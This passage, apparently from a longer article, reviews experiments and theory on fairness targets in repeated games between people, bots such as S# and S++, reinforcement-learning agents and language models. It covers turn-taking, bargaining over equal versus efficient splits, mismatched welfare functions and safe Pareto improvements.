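| One player always gets the squares | 40 and 10 | 40 and 10 |

Whiting and colleagues ran a larger study and paid players in cents. They call taking turns with the squares "efficient cooperation", and fair outcomes that need little interaction, such as 18 each, "aloof cooperation". The players' positions are nearly symmetric, so the egalitarian, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions all select taking turns with the squares. The study can therefore show whether people will take a risk to reach that target, but not which of the three solutions they prefer.

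With the 2015 points, giving up the squares first carries little risk. The player who does so gets 10 points instead of the 18 from the safe agreement. If the partner reciprocates, the player gets 40 in the next round, 22 more than under the safe agreement. Over two rounds, going first is worthwhile if the probability that the partner reciprocates is at least 8/22, or about 36%, provided the player can otherwise return to the safe agreement. If the rotation would then last for the rest of a 15-round game, a probability of about 8% is enough.

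### People, programs and mixed pairs

The first study had 40 people play 15 rounds in 20 pairs, without telling them the number of rounds. Half of the pairs could talk freely. The others had to stay silent, and blinders on the table hid their faces from each other. The silent pairs mostly settled on the safe agreement, and none of the ten took turns with the squares. Taking turns was common among the pairs that could talk, and four of them did so in all 15 rounds. People who could talk earned $1.08 a round, compared with $0.67 for those who could not.

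In simulations with 40 pairs per condition, two copies of S# often learned to take turns with the squares, whether or not they could exchange messages. They almost never used the safe agreement. They were also more likely than people to end up with one player always getting the squares.

Another 45 people played against Tibor, a robot with a screen for a face and a gripper for moving the blocks. They could always speak to it using a list of set phrases, but the robot's signals varied by condition. It either announced its plans and what it expected from the person, expressed emotions and followed the person's movements with its eyes, did all of these things, or gave no signals.

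With the silent robot, people cooperated in about a quarter of rounds, and three of 12 took turns with the squares for at least two rounds in a row. In every other condition, the cooperation rate was more than twice as high. The table shows the most typical result for each kind of pair.

| Pair | Without communication | With communication |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Safe agreement | Taking turns with the squares |
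| Two copies of S# | Taking turns with the squares | Taking turns with the squares |
| A person and S# | Fighting, with losses for both | Taking turns with the squares |

When the robot announced its plans, people's average earnings rose from $0.46 to $0.76 a round and the robot's from $0.76 to $1.04. Emotional signals alone also increased cooperation, perhaps because a robot that looks pleased or angry reveals something about what it will do next. In the 2015 study, comments on past moves helped much less than announced plans. Three or four of 12 people ended up taking turns with the squares when the program only commented, compared with nine when it also explained its plans.

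### Did people want the safer agreement?

Whiting and colleagues attribute the fighting to people considering risk and fairness as well as payoffs, while S# initially looks only for high payoffs. S# at first rejects the safe agreement that silent people usually reach, because its aspiration level starts too high. It accepts the agreement only after enough rounds with payoffs below that level.

This explains the program's side well, because the behaviour follows from its rule for choosing strategies. The 2015 study gives some further support. Its games lasted 51 rounds, and a longer game gives the aspiration level time to fall. Without messages, S++ reached the safe agreement with people about as often as people did with each other (in four or five of 12 pairings, compared with five of 12). But the two studies also differed in other ways, as the 2015 participants played on computers and didn't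 know whether their partner was a person.

The evidence about people's preferences is less clear. Of the 45 people who talked to the robot, 36 proposed or agreed to taking turns with the squares at some point. But only 12 made it their first proposal, and the list of set phrases may have given some of them the idea.

Some silent pairs may not have noticed the better agreement. Even in one pair that could talk, a player wanted to alternate between red and blue blocks until the partner suggested the squares and triangles. In another, one player said that alternating red and blue was ideal, and the other agreed without checking the sums. The low probabilities calculated above also support this explanation, because a player who saw the better agreement would have to be quite pessimistic, or very averse to risk, not to try it even once.

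People may have fought with the program more because its target was unfair than because they preferred a safe one. S# also tries to bully its partner. When the robot could announce its plans, it proposed in 12 of 22 games that it should always get the squares, while people made the same demand in only four. Across all conditions, the robot earned $0.90 a round and people earned $0.61.

People resist bullying by other people too. In one pair that could talk, the player who picked first took the squares for three rounds in a row. The partner wondered aloud whether to retaliate, then did, so neither got a valid set. From the next round on, they took turns.

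Eight people proposed to the silent robot that they take turns with the squares, but only three achieved this. Of the other five, one faced a robot that responded by trying to bully them, and two refused to let the robot have the squares when its turn came. Another picked a mixed set when the robot was offering the squares, and the last made the proposal only in the final round. When the robot gave signals of any kind, 23 of the 28 people who discussed this agreement with the robot eventually reached it. A version of S# that could aim only for the two fair agreements would help separate the effect of risk from the effect of bullying.

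### When equal shares cost money

In less symmetric games, equality can conflict with efficiency or with a larger total payoff. Economists have studied these conflicts in bargaining between people, mostly in one-shot negotiations rather than repeated games.

Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, had players divide lottery tickets, and each ticket gave its holder a chance to win that player's own prize. Suppose there are 100 tickets, and the prizes are $5 for one player and $20 for the other. If they split the tickets equally, their expected winnings are $2.50 and $10. If the first player gets 80 tickets and the second gets 20, each has expected winnings of $4.

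This design avoids the problem of measuring utility. A player either wins the prize or doesn't, so if we set the utility of winning at 1 and of losing at 0, expected utility is the probability of winning, whatever the player's attitude to risk. In these units the players are in identical positions, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each player 50 tickets. If the players care only about their own winnings, knowing the size of the other's prize should make no difference.

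Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, report that earlier experiments had found effects of information that the classical models leave out. They designed another experiment to separate the effects of what each bargainer knew. Players who know only their own prize can compare numbers of lottery tickets, but they need to know both prizes to compare expected winnings. People may therefore judge a machine that hides its payoffs by a different standard of fairness than one that shows them.

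*Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) directly varied how much players had to give up for an equal division. Its 112 participants bargained in 22 games, usually with a different partner each time. Each pair had two minutes to chat and agree on one of two or three options, and got nothing if they failed. Neither player had a stronger bargaining position. Agreements were binding, so nobody needed threats to enforce them. The results in the table below are therefore evidence of which division people choose, not of which one they would keep to in a repeated game.

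| Equal option | One unequal option (40, 120): chose equal | One unequal option: chose unequal | Two unequal options (40, 120) and (120, 40): chose equal | Two unequal options: chose unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80 | 93% | 2% | 95% | 4% |
| 70, 70 | 91% | 9% | 83% | 17% |
| 60, 60 | 64% | 30% | 79% | 13% |
| 50, 50 | 32% | 59% | 46% | 43% |
| 40, 40 | 5% | 93% | 4% | 85% |

The row with 60 points each happens to match the example game if we multiply that game's payoffs by 120/7. The egalitarian target of (3.5, 3.5) becomes (60, 60), and the Nash target of (7, 2.33) becomes (120, 40). When only one player could gain from inequality, as in the example game, 36 of 56 pairs chose the equal option, 17 chose the unequal one, and three failed to agree. So most pairs preferred the egalitarian target to the Nash target at these payoffs.

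No single solution fits the whole table. With two unequal options and self-interested players, the Nash solution requires every pair to switch from equality to inequality as the equal payoff falls from 70 to 60 points, because 70 × 70 is more than 40 × 120 and 60 × 60 is less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires every pair to choose equality as long as the equal option pays more than 40. But the share of pairs choosing equality declined gradually as the equal payoff fell, then dropped to almost nothing at 40 points, where one player could gain from inequality without the other losing anything. Galeotti and colleagues can explain the gradual decline if some people are selfish, some dislike inequality and some care about the total.

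Pairs chose the unequal option more often when it offered a larger total, even though it was also more unequal. Given a choice between (50, 50) and (40, 70), 36% of pairs chose the unequal option. That share rose to 59% when the favoured player would get 120 instead of 70, and to 61% at 240.

On average, pairs chose equality more often when there was an unequal option in each player's favour than when there was only one unequal option, apparently because equality then looked like a compromise. The Nash solution can't explain this, because its independence axiom implies that removing an option nobody chose should not change the agreement. A program could therefore make an egalitarian target more attractive by showing it between two unequal ones.

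When there were two unequal options, one favouring each player, many pairs played rock, paper, scissors in the chat to decide who would get the larger share. Nearly half of the unequal agreements in these games were reached this way, and the loser almost always honoured the result. This method gave both players an equal chance, much as turn-taking gives them equal averages when they meet repeatedly. Pairs almost never used it when only one player could gain from inequality, which suggests that they saw it as a way to choose between mirror-image options rather than a general way to settle conflicts.

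All these people were bargaining with other people. Some may have accepted a smaller share because they cared about what their partner would gain, and they might care less about the gains of a machine.

### Knowing that the partner is a machine

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, separated the effects of a partner's strategy and identity by deceiving some participants about whether they were playing a person or a bot. The 698 participants, recruited online, played a prisoner's dilemma for at least 50 rounds, about half with another person and the rest with the bot S++. Within each group, some were told the truth about their partner and the others were told the opposite.

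People cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and in 41% with other people. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, whether or not it was one, which eliminated S++'s advantage. The belief had no clear effect in the first round but lowered cooperation from the second, even after accounting for what the partner had done.

The researchers told another 190 people that they were playing with a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human, but this advice made essentially no difference. Communication seems to work better, since *Playing Against the Machine* found that a single exchange of messages removed the penalty.

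A partner's beliefs can also affect a learning program's target. In this experiment, S++ started with an aspiration level equal to the payoff from mutual cooperation. People defected more often when they knew they were playing a bot, so the aspiration level fell further in those games. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues note that this made S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A person's distrust can therefore lead the program to abandon a fair target that the person might later have accepted.

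Whiting and colleagues tested the role of identity in the Block Dilemma by having a human assistant carry out S#'s moves. The ten participants thought they were playing with an ordinary person, and neither player could communicate. They fought significantly more than silent pairs of people and earned only about half as much. The results were similar to those with the silent robot, so the program's strategy was probably the main cause of the fighting and low earnings. But with only ten or 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect of identity as small as ten percentage points.

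People may also take advantage of a machine because they expect it to cooperate. Karpus and colleagues reported this in experiments with one-shot games in 2021 and called it "algorithm exploitation". *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* later found that the tendency is not universal. A machine can't retaliate in a one-shot game, but in a repeated game, an agent that punishes deviations, as S++ does, gives people a reason not to exploit it. The one-shot results therefore don't show how often people would exploit such an agent in a repeated game.

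Even a threat that people know about may not produce the expected behaviour. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer and told them that it would follow the Grim strategy, which defects forever after a single defection. Participants had no reason to wonder about their partner's intentions or worry about being unfair to it, so they only had to work out whether cooperating earned more than defecting. Yet only 1–3% played exactly as a rational player would, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. An agent that plans its target and punishments for a perfectly rational partner will therefore often mispredict what a person does.

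## When two agents compute different fair targets

Two developers could each give their agent a sensible idea of fairness and still leave the agents unable to cooperate. Suppose the row player's agent in the example game aims for the Nash target and the column player's agent aims for the egalitarian one. In every 12 rounds, the row agent plays A ten times and the column agent plays A three times. They lose least if all three of the column agent's A rounds coincide with A rounds of the row agent:

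| Rounds | Row plays | Column plays | Payoffs in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | A | 8, 2 |
| 7 | A | B | 0, 3 |
| 2 | B | B | 2, 4 |

The totals are 28 and 35, or (2.33, 2.92) a round. Both agents would do better at the egalitarian target, which gives (3.5, 3.5). If the column agent instead plays two of its A rounds while the row agent plays B, the averages fall to (0.67, 2.42).

The mismatch hurts the row player more. The column player gets 3 instead of 2 in each of the seven disputed rounds, so it still gets more than the 2.33 it would get under the row player's target and has no reason to adopt that target. The row player could raise its own payoff from 2.33 to 3.5 by switching to the egalitarian schedule.

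The row agent can make its target attractive only by punishing, and the column agent may punish too. If each treats the other's first unexpected move as a deviation and refuses to deal from then on, both get 0. Choosing a target then becomes a game of its own:

| | Column agent: Nash | Column agent: egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent: Nash** | 7, 2.33 | 0, 0 |
| **Row agent: egalitarian** | 0, 0 | 3.5, 3.5 |

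This is a Battle of the Sexes with unequal payoffs. Either target is an equilibrium if both agents choose it, but the agents prefer different targets.

### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when separately trained agents meet in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They represent each idea of fairness as a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome for both players together, such as the sum of their payoffs or the smaller payoff. Normative disagreement arises when agents have learned to maximize different welfare functions.

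In the simplest example, two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach they get (4,1), if both choose Stravinsky they get (2,2), and otherwise they get nothing. Bach has the larger total, Stravinsky is the egalitarian choice, and a fair coin toss between them maximizes the product of the expected payoffs. In a symmetric version, with payoffs of (3,2) and (2,3), the coin toss would be acceptable under every welfare function that treats the players alike.

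The researchers repeated the asymmetric concert game many times and also built an asymmetric version of Coins in which two coins appear at once. The players must step on one coin together to collect it, which favours one of them. The other coin belongs to a single player. Always collecting the shared coins gives the largest total payoff, but payoffs are more equal if the disadvantaged player sometimes takes its own coins. For comparison, the researchers also tested the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coins, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate.

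One type of agent was a version of amTFT, the learning agent that cooperates until its partner gains by deviating. Stastny and colleagues let it pursue any welfare function, and made it punish by minimizing its partner's payoff instead of playing selfishly. They trained some of these agents to maximize total payoff and others to maximize total payoff minus a penalty for inequality. The other type, LOLA, has no explicit welfare function. As it learns, it accounts for how its own changes will affect what its partner learns.

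In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coins, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the two asymmetric games, separately trained agents that shared a welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. LOLA had the same problem in the concert game, because separate training runs settled on different concerts even though nobody had told the agents which to prefer.

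The table gives amTFT's scores in the asymmetric coin game. A pair scores 1 if it reaches the best outcome under any of the welfare functions in the experiment, and 0 if cooperation fails completely, so the score doesn't favour either side's idea of fairness.

| First player accepts | Partner accepts total only | Partner accepts equality only | Partner accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
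| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Mismatched agents scored 0.12 when the disadvantaged player aimed for equality and its partner aimed only for the highest total, and 0.92 when those aims were swapped. This is probably because disagreement does harm only when one player claims more than its partner's fair target allows. A disadvantaged player that aims for equality takes its own coins and is punished for it, while one that aims for the highest total leaves those coins alone, so its partner has no reason to punish it.

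These results come from small games where the agents knew each other's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues also discarded some training runs, including some from the concert game in which agents that were meant to maximize the total payoff learned the egalitarian outcome instead. The experiments therefore show how much harm a mismatch can do, but not how often one would occur in practice.

### The price of flexibility

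Flexible agents, which accept either norm, start by following one of them. If they notice their partner following another norm on their list, they choose again at random. They punish only behaviour that fits no norm on the list. Making just one agent flexible recovers most of the loss, raising the score from 0.12 to 0.91 if that agent is the first player and to 0.69 if it is the partner.

If two flexible agents each choose between two norms with equal probability, they match after two attempts on average. But each may favour a different norm, the one that suits it. If each chooses its own favourite 90% of the time, they match in only 18% of attempts and need between five and six attempts on average.

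A flexible agent also gives its partner a reason to be rigid. In the example game, a row agent that accepts both targets ends up at (3.5, 3.5) with a column agent that accepts only the egalitarian one. The column player's developer therefore does better by listing only the egalitarian target, at least against flexible partners. The row player's developer can reason the same way and list only the Nash target, which brings back the mismatch.

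Stastny and colleagues prove that no design avoids this tradeoff entirely. An agent that enforces the Nash target must hold a column player who insists on equality to at most 2.33, or that player would gain by deviating. Likewise, an agent that enforces the egalitarian target must hold the row player to at most 3.5. So when two enforcing agents disagree, the row player gets at most 3.5 and the column player at most 2.33. The column player got 2.92 in the first calculation only because the row agent followed its schedule without enforcing it.

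### Four simple remedies

**A shared standard** would remove the conflict if both developers adopted it, but they would also have to agree on the payoff units and on where the schedule starts. The egalitarian target depends on the units, so two egalitarian agents that measure the row player's payoffs differently would still compute different targets. If both agents follow the schedule A, B, B, B but one runs a round behind the other, their average payoffs can be as low as (1, 2.75).

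A weaker standard could at least exclude some demands. Stastny and colleagues suggest requiring that a target maximize some welfare function that treats the players alike. The outcome (2,4) fails this test because such a function must rank it equal to (4,2), and strict alternation gives both players more than (4,2). The same argument excludes every target with A in less than a quarter of the rounds. The standard still allows every target from the egalitarian one to the one with the largest total, so it would not settle this dispute.

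The agents could **bargain over the rule** using Murray and Gordon's alternating proposals, but these lead to roughly the Nash solution, so the result depends on what happens if bargaining breaks down. If the fallback is refusal, the agents end up at the row agent's target. If the fallback is for each to follow its own schedule without punishing, which gives (2.33, 2.92), they agree on about (3.79, 3.40), close to the column agent's target. An agent that objects to the Nash solution has little reason to accept a procedure that produces it.

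**Splitting the difference** between ten A rounds and three gives an average of 6.5 A rounds in every 12, for payoffs of (5.25, 2.92). The row player gains a great deal compared with the unpunished mismatch, but the column player gains nothing, because in the disputed rounds it gets 2 half of the time and 4 the other half, which averages the same 3 as before. Splitting also rewards exaggeration. If the row agent claims every round for project A and the column agent claims every round for project B, the midpoint is strict alternation, whatever they really think is fair.

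**Milder punishment** limits the damage while still giving the column agent a reason to yield. Suppose the agents pause their schedules whenever the row agent refuses to deal. With four refusals for every 12 scheduled rounds, the column agent's 35 points are spread over 16 rounds. That is 2.19 a round, less than the 2.33 it would get by accepting the Nash target. With three refusals it would break even. If the column agent holds out anyway, the row agent gets 1.75 a round instead of the 0 it would get from permanent refusal. The row agent could still get twice that by accepting equality, so milder punishment doesn't settle which agent should yield.

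### Making disagreement safe

Another approach changes what happens when the agents fail to resolve the dispute, without changing the dispute itself. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however the original dispute would have ended. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. If both send armies, they go to war and each loses 3. If both demand the desert without raising armies, there is no war and each gets 1.

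The countries can tell their representatives not to raise armies and to treat a clash of peaceful demands as being as bad as war. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. When those demands clash, each country gets 1 instead of losing 3. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the matching one, because a country that disarmed alone would invite an invasion.

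The owners of the two agents in the example game could make a similar agreement before the agents choose their targets. The agents would choose as if a mismatch still gave both players 0. If the targets matched, the agents would carry them out. If they didn't, the agents would take turns, which gives (5,3), instead of refusing to deal. If the chance of a mismatch is 40%, this adds 2 to the row player's expected payoff and 1.2 to the column player's. Both owners can see that they gain without knowing that chance or agreeing on who is right about fairness.

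The agents must not let the milder outcome of a mismatch change how they choose. If they counted a mismatch as (5,3), both would insist on their own targets, since the row player would get 5 by insisting rather than 3.5 by yielding, and the column player 3 rather than 2.33. They would then always end up taking turns, and a row player whose partner would have yielded would get 5 instead of 7. The agreement is safe only if the owners can bind their agents to choose by the original payoffs and can check each other's instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements based on commitments that players can verify afterwards.

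Players who act for themselves can't be told to ignore their real payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, therefore look for a new game with the same strategic structure, in which each player's payoffs are only stretched or shifted. This restriction rules out the agreement above. The payoffs at the two targets can't change because they are already efficient, and a stretch or shift that keeps both of a player's target payoffs the same also keeps the 0 the same.

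Side payments make such improvements far more common. Suppose the players meet once in the original example game, and neither knows whether they would end up at (B,B) or (R,R). They can agree that whenever their choices come to (B,B), they will carry out project A instead and the row player will pay the column player 2. They then get (6,4) instead of (2,4). To preserve the game's structure, the agreement must also give the row player 5.33 wherever it would have received 0, including after mutual refusal. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld's conditions don't allow any improvement for the column player. Its payoff of 2 at (A,A) can't change, because that outcome already has the largest total. Its other payoffs lie on both sides of 2, so rescaling them around 2 would lower some of them.

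This one-sidedness is typical. In 350,000 randomly generated two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a safe improvement in 9% without side payments and in 46% with them. In 71% of the games where side payments made a safe improvement possible, only one player could gain. These percentages are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting results in games between real companies or countries, which are not randomly generated.

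### Agents that can read each other's code

The owners in these examples lack reliable beliefs about what their agents will do. An owner confident that the other side will yield might see no need for an agreement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who have beliefs about what the others will do, though these may be wrong, and who submit programs that can read each other's code.

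Their programs first work out what would happen if each followed its original plan. If the result is inefficient, each program names a set of better outcomes that it would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they carry out their original plans.

It is hard to make an offer that the other side can't exploit. In the example game, the column player's worst efficient outcome is (8,2), so it could get 2 by conceding everything. The row program can therefore safely offer outcomes that give the column player 2. Likewise, the column program can safely offer outcomes that give the row player 2, its payoff at (2,4). Both sets of offers include (2,2), so two programs that would otherwise end up at (0,0) can at least agree on that.

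DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players will be willing to use programs with this guarantee if they are certain that their partners won't punish them for it. The guarantee is modest, since both players could do better by taking turns, and (2,2) is even worse than an unpunished mismatch. But the paper shows that players may fail to improve on the guarantee, even with repeated renegotiation.

If both agents accepted only targets between the Nash and egalitarian ones, the same reasoning would suggest a floor of (3.5, 2.33). Each player would then get what it would have got by yielding, which is also the most that two enforcing agents can get when they disagree. But neither would lose anything by insisting, so a row player whose partner would otherwise have yielded could end up with 3.5 instead of 7.

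### The same dispute one level up

An agreement about mismatches has to name a replacement outcome, and the players may disagree about that too. The row player would rather replace refusal with (7, 2.33) and the column player with (3.5, 3.5). Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. Without side payments, the players' interests conflicted over which improvement to choose in 35% of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games that had an improvement. With side payments, they conflicted in only 18% of the games that had one, because so many of those improvements benefit only one player.

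The other remedies have the same weakness. Agents with several norms need a rule for switching between them, which Stastny and colleagues call a higher-order norm, and the agents may have different rules. Agents that bargain need to agree on a procedure and a fallback. Agents can disagree about any choice that affects how the gains are divided, whether it is a target, a rule for choosing targets or a rule for choosing rules.

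The regress can stop in two ways. First, the players can reach a choice that doesn't affect the division. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the rule for picking an outcome from the overlap is such a choice, because each player could adjust its set of acceptable outcomes to get the same result under either rule. The players still have to use the same rule, but neither has a reason to fight over which one. Second, one player can accept whatever safe improvement its partner proposes. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that even this player usually gains, since any replacement for a damaging conflict is likely to help both sides. The player also gives up less by yielding on the replacement than by yielding on the target, because the replacement matters only if the agents' targets don't match.

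Agents may still refuse safe improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and his co-authors worked, gives three reasons in a research agenda. A partner that accepts the agreement may demand more because conflict has become less harmful. A partner that stays out may also bargain harder against an agent known to accept such agreements. And the two sides may insist on different improvements. To address the first problem, an agent could prove that it is making the same demands it would have made if its partner had refused the agreement.

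The timing of commitments also matters. In one example from the agenda, two AI systems each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Neither can then adjust to the other's demand. According to the agenda, DiGiovanni and colleagues' results assume simultaneous commitments, and one of their algorithms needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

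### Do language models share a standard?

Language models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they might arrive at the same target without agreeing on it beforehand. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) finds some evidence of a common tendency. In a game about sharing network resources and another about competing firms, models tended to maximize the total payoff when the prompt asked them to consider several rounds and explained that the game was not zero-sum. The paper notes that these results depend on the prompt and the model. In the example game, two models with this tendency would agree on (8,2), but the column player's owner would then have a reason to instruct its model differently.

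Copies of one model can coordinate without communicating. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies independently chose the same option in a one-shot game and received payoffs of 3 and 2, compared with 1.2 each in the equilibrium where both randomise. Agents from different developers can't rely on this.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring incompatible demands. In its bargaining task, two players claim items without communicating and can lose points for contested claims. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B made few contested claims and did substantially better than the smaller GPT-oss-20B. More reasoning effort did not improve the models' payoffs.

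Agents that cooperate well with unfamiliar partners may not do so when they disagree about what is fair. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language-model agents kept up their performance with new partners in cooperative games, where the players wanted the same outcome, whereas agents trained by reinforcement learning did much worse. It adds that when interests conflict, it is unclear why a language model fails to cooperate. An experiment to measure how often fair targets differ would have to pair models from different developers in an asymmetric game and record the division each model aimed for and whether they reached an agreement.
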